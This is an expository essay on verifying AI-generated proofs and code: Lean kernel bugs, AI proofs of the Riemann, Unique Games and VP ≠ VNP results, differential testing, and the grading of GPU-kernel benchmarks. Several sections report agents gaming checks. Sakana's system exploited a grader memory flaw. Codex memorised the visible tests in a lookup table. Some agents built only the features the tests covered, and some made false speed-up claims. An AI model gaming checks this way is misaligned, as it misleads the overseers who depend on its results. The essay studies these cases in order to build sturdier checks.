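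The kernel itself was sound, and the extra axiom revealed the trick. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days after it. Sutherland checked the Riemann proof with Lean 4.33.1, the last stable version with this bug, but the proof's main theorems use only the three standard axioms, so they can't depend on the bug.

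Two bugs in July 2026 were more serious because they were in the kernel. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed a malicious program to get any theorem accepted, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel, so comparator was safe, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*. Six days later, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* announced a fix for a bug that did defeat comparator. Ramana Kumar had discovered that the kernel skipped part of its type checking for certain complicated data types. An independent checker, nanoda, didn't have this flaw. But Kumar wrote one proof that exploited both the kernel bug and a separate bug in nanoda, so running two checkers isn't a complete defence.

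Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, attributes part of this spike to AI models having become very good at finding bugs. The Lean community responded by encouraging independent checkers. There are now 36, and Breitner wrote one that comes with a formal proof of its own correctness. He has not yet seen an agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to. Buzzard looked for signs of such an exploit in the Fermat proof by having an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He read the hundred or so lines it returned and found that they defined a harmless convenience command.

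A newly discovered bug in the kernel can cast doubt on old proofs, but this is easy to deal with because anyone can run the stored proofs through the corrected kernel.

### The AI proofs of late 2026

OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard methods give is as hard as solving the hardest problems in NP. The Lean version showed that the proof was correct before anyone understood it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper close to unreadable without AI help. She had to ask OpenAI's Astra model to combine claims from all over the paper to find out what one component of the argument achieved (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

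The conjecture was one of hundreds of results that OpenAI released that day, and only about a third came with formal proofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the company's warning that some of the others "could have issues". A reader can treat the formally proved results as settled and the rest as ordinary drafts.

People had understood the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture by the time it became public. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with dramatically fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs on most inputs. The startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof with an internal Anthropic model and shared it with researchers at MIT and Stanford. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) reorganised it into four main steps, connected each to earlier work,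 and accepted weaker numerical bounds to make the ideas clearer. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) gives two reasons for believing the proof, which he had not yet understood himself: the Lean certificate and the experts' understanding.

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP. The determinant and the permanent are two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, and their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. There is a fast method for calculating the determinant. The new proofs establish that no method using only addition and multiplication can calculate the permanent quickly. For an *n*-by-*n* grid, Anthropic's proof shows that such a method needs at least exp(Ω((log *n*)^(4/3))) operations, and OpenAI's shows that it needs at least exp(Ω((log *n*)^(5/4))). Any polynomial in *n* is only exp(O(log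 *n*)), so both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial.

Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic released a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI's Lean version has about 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, considers this certification well beyond what a journal would normally demand. Mathematicians didn't need to check the steps again, but they did need to read the final statement, which is easy to misread. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate. The permanent is therefore not hard over every field, even though "VP ≠ VNP over every field", the title of Anthropic's paper, is true. For those number systems, the proof has to use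 a different polynomial.

The Riemann proof received the most thorough public check. Within a day of its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement is correct, that the code compiles, that the code proves that statement, and that the proof is valid. Only the first depended on human judgement, and experts had already checked the statement because it was part of Mathlib before the proof existed. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools compared the statements, and several kernels accepted the proof.

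But people want more from a proof than correctness. Mathlib will not currently take in the Fermat code because its maintainers don't accept AI reviews and already have about 3,000 open pull requests. They want code that others can read and build on, which the kernel doesn't measure.

### Proving that software is correct

The same kernel can check a proof about a program. The statement being proved is then a specification of what the program must do on every input, and the main difficulty shifts from checking the code to writing the specification.

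Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. On its own, this theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller than the original, so two functions that merely copied their input would satisfy it.

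*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tested lean-zip by having a Claude agent attack it, with the theorems removed so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified. The agent ran the program on over 105 million generated inputs and found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it did find two bugs outside the proofs. One was in the archive reader, which had no specification and crashed on a 156-byte file whose contents were listed as several exabytes. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on and that the proofs assume is correct.

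Writing the specification can take up most of the human effort. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, formalising a cryptography paper took one or two times the human effort of writing it, down from the usual ten. People spent most of that time on statements and definitions, which they reviewed over dozens of rounds. A full cryptographic protocol can require them to audit a thousand lines of Lean.

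That effort pays off when the specification is reused many times. Suppose an agent produces 500 successive versions of a compression routine, each meant to be faster than the last. A ten-minute review of each version by an engineer at $90 an hour would cost $7,500. A full day of the engineer's time on the specification would instead cost $720, and the kernel could then check all 500 versions against it. But a mistake in the specification would affect every version.

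Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that tests can't provide the same assurance as proofs. If a bug affects a share *ε* of inputs, the chance that *k* random tests all miss it is (1 − *ε*)^*k*. A bug that affects one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of going undetected in 1,000 random tests. Well-chosen tests do better than random ones, but they still cover only a finite number of inputs.

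The researchers, mostly at Stanford, tested this on two sets of small programming tasks in Lean, Verina and VeriBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 received a formal specification for each task and wrote a program. If the program compiled and passed the tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct. If those failed, the model had up to 50 more to prove it wrong by finding an input for which the program violated the specification.

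| Outcome | Opus 4.6, Verina | Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, Verina | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 29 | 1 | 35 | 1 |
| Proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the tests, no proof either way | 113 | 59 | 101 | 43 |
| Failed the tests | 10 | 61 | 8 | 52 |
| Did not compile | 37 | 32 | 45 | 57 |
| Total | 189 | 153 | 189 | 153 |

Of the 382 programs that passed the tests, the models proved only 66 (17%) correct. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the others were probably correct too. The models proved none of the programs wrong, so the experiment gives no evidence that the tests let bad programs through. It mainly measures how well the two models could write proofs. Both are older than the agents that formalised Fermat's theorem, so a current agent would probably do much better.

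If the specification is right and the kernel is sound, a wrong result never passes a proof checker, no matter how many times the agent retries. With an ordinary check, each retry is another chance for an error to get through. A low rate of accepted proofs is therefore a limited problem in a closed loop, since the agent may run out of budget but won't add errors to the project.

The researchers then turned to six real bugs from SWE-bench. This benchmark is built from past problems in open-source Python projects, and its tests also have flaws. For each of the six bugs, the project's tests had accepted the faulty code. The researchers wrote a Lean specification based on the bug report, then proved that the repaired code met it and that the faulty code didn't. The specifications had a median length of 28 lines. The proofs are about Lean models of the code, so a reviewer also has to check that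 the models behave like the original Python.

One bug was in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A function was supposed to generate the derangements of a list, meaning the rearrangements in which no item keeps its place. It compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. Given [1, 0], it accepted [1, 0], in which nothing has moved, because both positions differ from the sorted copy [0, 1]. The specification requires every accepted candidate to differ from the original list in every position. The old code fails this specification, and the repaired code passes.

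But a function that rejected every candidate would also pass. The researchers left this gap on purpose because they only needed to distinguish one bug from its repair. In a closed loop, an agent could satisfy the specification with a function that never returns anything. To prevent this, someone would have to add a second requirement that the function accept every true derangement. Amrollahi and colleagues warn of a more extreme case, where a specification begins with a condition no input can meet, so every program satisfies the specification.

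The six cases came from about twenty attempts. The researchers left out some of the other attempts because those relied on assumptions that didn't hold across the wider project. Roughly half of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks involve mathematical libraries, for which Mathlib already supplies many of the definitions. Most of the groundwork for proofs is still missing for code that spans several files, keeps data between calls or runs several processes at once.

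## Programs compared with a reference implementation

Writing a formal specification takes a lot of work, but for some tasks a working program can serve as one. When an agent translates an old billing program into a new language, the new program should charge every customer what the old one charged. Differential testing checks this by running both programs on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. It covers only the inputs tested, while comparing compiled code, as in the check for type annotations, covers every input. But differential testing allows the new program to differ from the old one in everything except its results.

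Comparing a new program with the old one also takes little human effort. For an ordinary test, someone has to work out the right answer, which limits how many tests a project can have. When the old program supplies the answers, a script can generate and run tests for hours. With 200,000 random tests, a bug that affects one input in 10,000 has about a two-in-a-billion chance of going undetected.

In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) produced tests this way for 200 open-source programs, including the video converter FFmpeg and the database SQLite. An agent tried each program on varied inputs and recorded the program's printed text, its exit code and the files it wrote. The researchers threw out any test that the original program didn't pass every time, since some outputs, such as timestamps, change from run to run. They also threw out tests that a dummy program could pass.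 This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. According to *SpecFirst* (2026), the tests run only 79.7% of the original programs' lines on average.

### Anthropic's C compiler

In early 2026, sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote from scratch a compiler for C, the main language of the Linux kernel. The Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes the setup in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Each agent worked in its own container without internet access. It claimed a task by adding a text file to the shared project, merged its changes when it finished, and started again in a fresh session. No agent directed the others. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of Rust at a cost of just under $20,000.

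The compiler can build FFmpeg, SQLite, the database PostgreSQL, the game Doom and a version of Linux that boots on three families of processor. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the "torture" tests for GCC, the established free compiler that served as the reference.

At first, each agent picked a different failing test from these suites. This stopped working when they reached the Linux kernel, which is one huge task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini then wrote a script that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files were not the problem. If it failed, the script could recompile some of them with GCC and try again.

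Suppose the new compiler has made a mistake in one of 64 files. Compiling half of the remaining suspect files with GCC each time finds the faulty file in six builds. A broken kernel shows that something is wrong, and GCC helps locate the mistake. The agents were now looking at different files, so they could fix different bugs in parallel. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler had compiled both files in a particular pair, and finding these pairs took a further search.

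Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the scripts around them, and kept changing them as the agents ran into trouble. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added an automatic check to block changes that broke working code. Agents could also spend hours running tests, so he added a fast mode that ran a 1% or 10% sample. Each agent's sample stayed the same, which let it tell when it had broken something. The samples varied between agents and together covered all the files. He kept the printed results to a few lines because long printouts fill up the limited amount of text a model can work with.

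The tests checked whether compiled programs worked, but a slow program could still pass. Even with all optimisations on, the new compiler produces less efficient code than GCC does with all of them off. Carlini also rates the compiler's own Rust code as reasonable but nowhere near an expert's. He assigned one agent to make the compiled programs faster and another to improve code quality, but he describes no test that would reject slow programs or a clumsy design.

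Another weakness is that the new compiler relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on x86 processors. That step needs a piece of 16-bit code that fits into 32 kilobytes, a limit Linux strictly enforces. The new compiler's version took up over 60 kilobytes, and the agents couldn't shrink it, even though the limit gave them a clear check.

The 99% pass rate also overstated how well the compiler handled programs outside the test suites. Regehr (2026) reports that the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 random programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen, two generators that his research group built for testing compilers. One bug involved unsigned numbers, which can't be negative. In C, negating an unsigned 32-bit 8 gives 4,294,967,288, but the compiler could treat the result as −8.

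Regehr then set up a loop of his own. YARPGen generated programs until the compiler got one wrong, and another tool shrank that program to a few lines. OpenAI's coding agent Codex then fixed the bug, using GCC and LLVM, another established compiler, as references. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 YARPGen programs and about 200,000 Csmith programs ran overnight without an error. The Csmith result is stronger evidence because Codex had been fixing only bugs that YARPGen found.

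Codex went badly wrong once, when the shrinking produced a program with undefined behaviour, for which the C standard defines no correct result. Two correct compilers can produce different results from such a program, so there may have been no bug to fix. Regehr noticed and discarded the change, but a closed loop might have kept it.

### When agents build their own checks

Regehr's loop relied on compilers and generators that people had spent years developing. Agents do much worse when they have to build the check themselves, judging by an experiment from September 2026. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, the programmer Dan Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol implement the Zstd compression format in Rust from its published specification. The agents had no internet access and never saw the tests used to score them.

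Luu tried 26 versions of the prompt. One gave no advice on testing, and the others each added a short instruction, such as "Use Lean 4" or "Make no mistakes". Four further versions came with a longer file of testing instructions. Luu ran each of the 30 versions 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at a higher setting, for a total of about 4,800 runs. The score was the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

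In the table, fuzzing means running a program on random inputs. Property-based testing means checking a general rule on many generated inputs, for example that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. No technique did much better than the rest, and the prompt without advice scored well above average. Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from the exact ranking. Luu also looked at what the agents had done.

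| Instruction | What the agents did in 160 runs |
|---|---|
| Differential testing | 135 compared something, but none wrote two full implementations |
| Fuzzing | Most used random bytes, which the program rejects as invalid; 10 generated structured inputs, and about half of those found real bugs |
| QuickCheck, a property-based testing library | 63 checked only a single property |
| Lean 4 | Most proofs concerned arithmetic, away from the parts likely to have bugs |
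| Verus, a proof tool for Rust | The proofs covered abstract properties and often assumed what they set out to prove |
| Kani, a model checker for Rust | One run found a significant bug |
| Test-driven development (tests before code) | Agents wrote twice as many tests, but often avoided the hard cases |

Differential testing came third from last. The agents had no copy of the real Zstd program, so they could compare their work only with a second version they wrote themselves, which tended to repeat the bugs in the first. The result is not evidence against comparing a program with a real reference.

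Comparing a program with a second version may not help, because both can contain the same mistake. For example, a formula in Zstd adds 32,512 to a number made from two bytes. Many agents used the binary operation "or" instead, which gives the same result as addition only if the two numbers have no binary digit 1 in the same place. If the number is 256, the right answer is 32,768, but "or" gives 32,512. Some agents made this mistake even though they had used an automated solver to prove facts about the calculation. Comparison with the real Zstd program would expose the error on the first file for which the two operations give different results, but comparison with a second version containing the same mistake would never expose it.

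The agents often overlooked the same things in their tests as in their code. Zstd reverses the order of some data, and agents that forgot this often tested their programs on data that reads the same in both directions. Luu wrote the short instruction file that got the highest score, and in it told agents to choose tests on which plausible readings of the specification give different results. At least one agent with this file still made the reversal mistake and missed it because its test data read the same in both directions.

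These results come from one model and mainly one task, though Luu got similar results on the email protocol IMAP, with 40 runs per prompt. In Luu's experience, looking at what an agent has done and then adding a few more sentences of guidance can often correct the problem.

A second implementation is more useful when it is independent. In an earlier post, Luu describes using language models to program the hard-to-interpret rules of the board game Guards of Atlantis 2. Another programmer, Pedro Oliveira, had done the same with a very different method. Comparing the two programs revealed about ten bugs in each, although mistakes that both share probably remain.

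### When the agent can run the comparison

Even with a good reference, an agent that can run the comparison while it works may build only what the comparison covers. In the experiment with the rebuilt data table, Ma and colleagues checked four functions in each delivered library: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and keyboard navigation. The eleven runs that used the tests all had near-perfect test scores. But in 8 of the 44 checks on those runs, the library had no working version of the function, and in another 12 it had one that the demonstration page never used.

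To confirm that a library function was unused, the researchers replaced it with code that does nothing and reran the tests. In one Claude run, disabling the resizing function cut the number of passing resizing tests from 29 to 17. The same change in a GPT-5.5 run left all 29 passing, because the demonstration page had its own copy of the function.

Some prompts told the agents to use the tests "as a development aid, not as the goal". With this instruction, Claude's three libraries stayed intact, but both GPT-5.5 runs that used the tests left three of the four functions unused. In a third run, GPT-5.5 never ran the tests it had access to and delivered a real library that passed 161 of them. Claude's libraries still lacked the packaging file needed to publish them, although Claude had included that file in all three runs without access to the tests.

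The tests operated the demonstration page in a browser, so their results didn't show whether a behaviour came from the library or from the page. In *The Check Becomes the Spec*, Crosley recommends a final check that imports the library as an outside developer would, along with tests the agent never sees.

An agent can also store the answers to a fixed set of tests. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents built programs such as a C compiler with access to some tests but not others. In one run, Codex compiled the visible test programs with GCC, recorded their outputs and put them in a 2,900-line lookup table. This table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the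 visible tests.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents built each feature as a separate piece that didn't work with the others. One database passed all the visible tests, which tested features one at a time, but only 35% of the hidden tests, which combined features.

Generating new inputs for every check prevents a program from passing with a lookup table, and a good generator will also combine features. But an agent could still write a program that passes each input to the reference and returns its answer. Yang and colleagues count this as cheating, along with looking up the original source code. When they gave four models internet access, model graders flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of tasks for three of them, mostly for looking up source code. It is safest to cut off internet access while the agent works and to test its program on a machine where the reference isn't installed.

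### Copied bugs and untested inputs

Differential testing needs a reference program whose behavior the new program should match. Translations and rewrites have one, but a new feature doesn't, and for a bug fix the old program gives the wrong answer. In both cases, developers can still compare the new version with the old one to check that everything else has stayed the same.

The old program's bugs also become part of the specification. Ma and colleagues intended their agents to reproduce any bug in the original table. Even widely used references have bugs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reported more than 325 bugs found with Csmith, and every compiler tested silently produced wrong code for some valid programs. If the reference is wrong and the agent's program is right, the comparison falsely rejects the program. The agent can then pass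 only by copying the mistake, and the comparison falsely accepts the incorrect program.

A second reference can help reveal errors. If a C program without undefined behaviour gives different results when compiled with GCC and LLVM, and the C standard allows only one result, at least one of the compilers is wrong. The specification can also be unclear. Luu dropped one test from the Zstd task because the real Zstd program failed it and the specification was ambiguous on that point.

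With only one reference, a person may have to look at the differences. Suppose a company runs 400,000 old invoices through its new billing program and 60 come out differently. At five minutes per invoice and $90 an hour, reading all 60 costs $450. Some will be new bugs, which an agent can fix. Others may be cases where the old program overcharged customers, and someone at the company has to decide what to do about that.

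A comparison can reveal differences only on inputs that someone has tried. After the compiler handled 200,000 YARPGen programs without an error, Regehr could be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one in 67,000 programs of that kind. But YARPGen generates only a subset of C, so the figure may not hold for programs that people write. Old invoices have the same problem, since they include no customers from countries where the company doesn't yet operate.

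Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) explain that a test-program generator can stop finding bugs because its own biases keep it away from parts of the compiler. Csmith had apparently stopped finding bugs in the then-current versions of GCC and LLVM, but other techniques found many more. A loop that fixes whatever one generator finds will eventually reach the point where that generator finds nothing but bugs remain, so it makes sense to run a second generator only after the loop ends.

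## Speed measurements and other numerical scores

Anthropic's C compiler passed nearly all its tests even though the programs it produced were slow, because the tests checked only whether the programs worked. A loop meant to make code faster has to time the code, which gives a number rather than a pass or fail.

A numerical score is more informative than a pass-or-fail result because it ranks attempts. Suppose an agent writes three correct versions of a program, which take 9, 7 and 4 milliseconds. All three pass the test suite, but the times show which version to build on, and comparing the versions may reveal what made the difference. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the system shows a model up to five correct earlier versions, sorted from slowest to fastest, before asking it for new code.

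A numerical score also makes a flaw in the check more harmful. A program that exploits a flaw in a test suite gets the same pass as a correct program, and the loop stops there. A loop that uses a score keeps going, so if a flaw in the timer makes a program look twice as fast as it is, that program outranks the accurately timed ones, and later attempts can copy it and exploit the flaw further.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

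A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor and does the intensive arithmetic of machine learning, such as multiplying two large grids of numbers. It is unrelated to Lean's kernel or the Linux kernel. Programmers write kernels for Nvidia's processors in CUDA, an extension of C and C++, and few people do it well.

*KernelBench* (2025) tests whether language models can write GPU kernels. Each of its 250 tasks comes with a reference implementation in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and the model has to write a kernel that gives the same outputs in less time. The speed-up is PyTorch's time divided by the kernel's, so a kernel that takes 2 milliseconds where PyTorch takes 6 has a speed-up of 3.

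In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which generated kernels with language models, timed them and combined the best into new ones. The company claimed that its kernels ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reports speed-ups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another, with a median of 1.34 times over all 250 tasks.

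Outsiders failed to confirm the speed-ups, and by 24 February Sakana AI had issued a correction. In some cases the system had used a memory flaw in the grading code to avoid the correctness check, and it had also found loopholes in the tasks. The company apologised, strengthened the grading code and began revising its paper. Before the announcement, the company had caught one other kind of cheating and thrown out results that the system had copied from an earlier PyTorch run.

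The largest speed-up in a set is most exposed to such flaws, because it comes from whichever task the system exploited best. A few false results hardly change the median but can change the average considerably. A single kernel with a false speed-up of 120 adds about 0.6 to the average of 200 tasks. In Sakana AI's follow-up paper from September 2025, a later version of the system had an average speed-up of 3.13 on 200 KernelBench tasks. When Lange and colleagues left out the tasks with loopholes, the average fell to 1.49.

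### How kernel graders guard against cheating

Some KernelBench tasks let wrong kernels pass because the correct output was the same whatever the input. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares adding up to 1 and then takes their average. For a list of *n* numbers the average is always 1/*n*, so a kernel could return a constant and skip the calculation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, excluded 43 tasks with this or similar faults. The benchmark's developers later repaired many of the tasks, as Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes.

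Graphics processors round their results, so a grader has to allow small differences from the reference. A common limit was 0.01. If all the correct values are around 0.005, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. *The FM Agent* (2025) lowers the limit to 0.0001. This may reject some correct kernels, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding.

A kernel also runs many threads at once, and if they interfere, the answer can be right on one run and wrong on the next. *AutoKernel* (2026) runs five correctness trials and three more runs to see whether the result repeats. A proof could show that a kernel is correct for every input. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026), one agent writes a kernel and another tries to prove in Lean that it matches the PyTorch code. Even with a proof, the kernel has to be timed to see whether it is faster.

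Newer graders keep the timer out of the agent's reach. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) uses a separate judge that tests each submission on hidden inputs and does all the timing. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) describes a kernel task in which the judge supplies fresh inputs for every timed call and checks every output. This closed a loophole in an earlier version of the task, where kernels could reuse stored outputs.

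Another check compares the reported time with the shortest time the hardware physically allows. Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates this minimum for multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 grids on an H100, an Nvidia processor. The job takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, arithmetic operations. The H100 can do at most 990 trillion a second, so the calculation needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but this can happen during the calculation, so it doesn't raise the minimum. If a kernel appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds, either it skipped some of the work or the timer is wrong. An agent can't change this limit, since it depends only on the task and the processor's specifications. But the check catches only impossible times. If the fastest kernel that does all the work takes 0.25 milliseconds, a false result of 0.15 would still pass.

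The lab also made many tasks longer. One had taken 0.013 milliseconds on an H100, so short that the fixed overhead of launching a kernel could take longer than the calculation. Most tasks now take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. Faster processors will shorten them again, so someone will have to keep adjusting their sizes.

Whenever the lab patches an exploit, new ones appear that are often harder to detect, so the lab recommends that people read any high-scoring kernel. *SyclKittens* (2026), about a programming library for Intel's graphics processors, describes a similar rule. Generated code enters the project's kernel suite only after tests, timing and human review.

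Graders can also convert the speed-up back into a pass or a fail. In *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?*, Du (2026) gave Claude Code the same tasks with different descriptions of how people would use its code. In one version, the code would become training data for a new model and nobody would review it. In the kernel tasks, a session passed only if the kernel compiled, matched the reference on newly generated random inputs and beat the reference's time. The agent's own account of its work didn't count, as Zafar (2026) points out in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked*.

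With a 60-minute limit, about nine in ten kernels passed under every prompt, although sessions with the unreviewed-training-data prompt took 25% longer. In an earlier round with a 20-minute limit, the pass rate for that prompt was 25% lower than for the plain task. Some of that gap probably came from slower work rather than worse kernels, because the shorter limit affected the prompts unevenly.

Under this rule, a false 100-fold speed-up counts no more than a real 1.1-fold one, so an agent gains nothing by exploiting a flaw further. But the agent also loses the ranking by speed that made the number useful. One compromise is to show the agent the times but accept its work based only on the pass-or-fail result.

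Du's second task was to repair a bug in a script that trains a small language model. Du ran each repaired script and passed it if the model's lowest error on held-out text was between 1.361 and 1.511, the range for the script without the bug. All 162 sessions passed. The lower limit is useful because an error far below the correct script's would more likely come from a broken measurement than from an unusually good repair.

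### Speed-ups claimed in real projects

Most projects have no grader like KernelBench's. An agent opens a pull request that describes a speed-up, and a maintainer decides whether to believe it. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 performance fixes that six coding agents had submitted to 582 open-source projects. By October 2025, 625 (57%) of the 1,105 closed fixes had been merged and the other 480 rejected. In *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?*, Opu, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2025) found that projects reject agents' performance changes more often than the agents' other changes.

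Codex, Claude Code and Google's Jules each had 73% of their fixes accepted, GitHub Copilot 50%, Cursor 42% and Devin 30%. These rates are weak evidence of which agent writes the best fixes, because people who use Codex or Claude Code usually open the pull request from their own account, and they merged most of the accepted fixes themselves. Acceptance also depended on the project. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Qi and colleagues found no association between acceptance and the tests that came with a fix. Someone asked for a measurement in only 3% of the rejection threads.

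To check whether the claims in rejected fixes were true, the researchers drew 30 rejected fixes that reported a measurement and could run 23 of them. A Claude Opus agent, which wasn't told that the projects had rejected the fixes, ran the same workload three times on the old code and three times on the new. A numerical claim counted as true if the measured improvement was at least half the claimed one. For example, if a fix claimed to make the code 2 times as fast, the new code had to run at least 1.5 times as fast as the old.

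Six of the 23 claims held up, four partly held up and 13 failed. Of the 13, six fixes made the code slower, five made no measurable difference, one crashed and one didn't contain the change it described. One fix, for an add-on to the graphics program Blender, made a benchmark 57 times slower. Its description included a before-and-after comparison, but both measurements came from the same version of the code. The failure rate is uncertain because the agent had to invent the workload for 16 of the 23 fixes, and some fixes may help on workloads it didn't try.

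The researchers tested 30 merged fixes more thoroughly, running each version 12 times at each of three workload sizes. Eighteen produced an improvement that met their criterion, three fell short of the claimed speed-up, and nine showed no significant gain or were slower. The researchers chose and measured the merged fixes differently from the rejected ones, so these results don't show that maintainers recognise good fixes.

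Fourteen of the merged fixes also changed what the program did in ways that their descriptions didn't mention. One replaced a simple search through a list of keys with a binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list. It was 9% slower with 4 keys and 4.8 times faster with 600, but it failed to find a key if someone had added the keys in descending order. This fix would still have scored well on a timed test with a large workload.

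The tests supplied with the fixes were little help. Of the 28 merged fixes whose tests ran on the old code, 17 had tests that passed there too, so those tests couldn't have detected a missing improvement. One rejected fix came with a test that allowed 100 milliseconds for a function that had taken about 0.04 milliseconds before the change. A closed loop would need a test that uses a workload of realistic size, fails on the old code and passes on the new. It would also need a separate comparison of the outputs.

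### When the fastest time is luck

Times vary from run to run, for example because other programs share the machine. Qi and colleagues cite standard deviations from 0.03% to over 100% of the average time for benchmarks on cloud computers. Even small variations mislead a loop that tries many candidates and keeps the fastest.

Suppose every candidate really takes 10 milliseconds, and the error in each timing is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 milliseconds. If the loop times each candidate once, the expected results are as follows.

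| Candidates | Average best time | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 ms | 0% |
| 10 | 9.69 ms | 3.1% |
| 100 | 9.50 ms | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.35 ms | 6.5% |

When a search reports only its fastest measured candidate, the reported saving grows with the number of attempts, even if no candidate is faster. AutoKernel runs 50 to 300 experiments per problem, so searches with many attempts are realistic. *CudaForge* (2025) reports the fastest correct kernel among the candidates for each task. A speed-up chosen this way includes some luck unless someone times the winning kernel again.

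Timing the winner again works because its lucky error doesn't carry over, so the new time is 10 milliseconds on average. The average of 25 new runs has a standard deviation of 0.04 milliseconds, which is small enough to show that the 5% saving isn't real. This takes 125 runs in total, 100 to choose a winner and 25 to test it. Timing every candidate 25 times would take 2,500 runs, and the fastest average would still look 1% better than it is.

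If the candidates really do differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. Suppose their true times have a standard deviation of 0.1 milliseconds, half that of the timing error. With normal distributions, the genuine share of the lead is on average

0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²) = 1/5.

The best of 100 candidates would then appear to save 5.6% but really save only 1.1%.

Significance tests don't remove the problem if the agent can keep submitting. HPCAgent-Bench counts a speed-up only if it is statistically significant. But with the usual 5% threshold, an agent that submits 20 kernels no faster than the reference has a 64% chance of at least one passing, if the tests are independent. The final measurement should therefore use new runs, and the loop shouldn't be able to repeat it until a kernel passes.

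The order of the runs also matters, because a processor that slows down as it heats up makes whichever version runs second seem slower than it is. For the merged fixes, Qi and colleagues ran the old version, the new one twice and then the old one again. If each run is slower than the one before by 1% of the first run's time, the old version's runs are delayed by 0% and 3%, and the new version's by 1% and 2%. Both average 1.5%, so the slowdown cancels out.

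Timing a kernel again can reveal a lucky result but not cheating, because a kernel that fools the timer once will probably fool it again. Repeated timing also misses kernels that are fast only on the benchmark's inputs. Hidden tasks can catch many of these kernels. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compared agents' scores on visible and hidden tasks. In 73.8% of its KernelBench experiments, the visible score improved and the hidden one did not. The share of all runs with such a gap rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% after 100. The paper calls all of these gaps reward hacking, though they can also come from overfitting, where a program fits the visible tasks too closely without any trick. Asking the agent to criticise its own work reduced the KernelBench figure by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases and gave no consistent benefit on algorithm problems.

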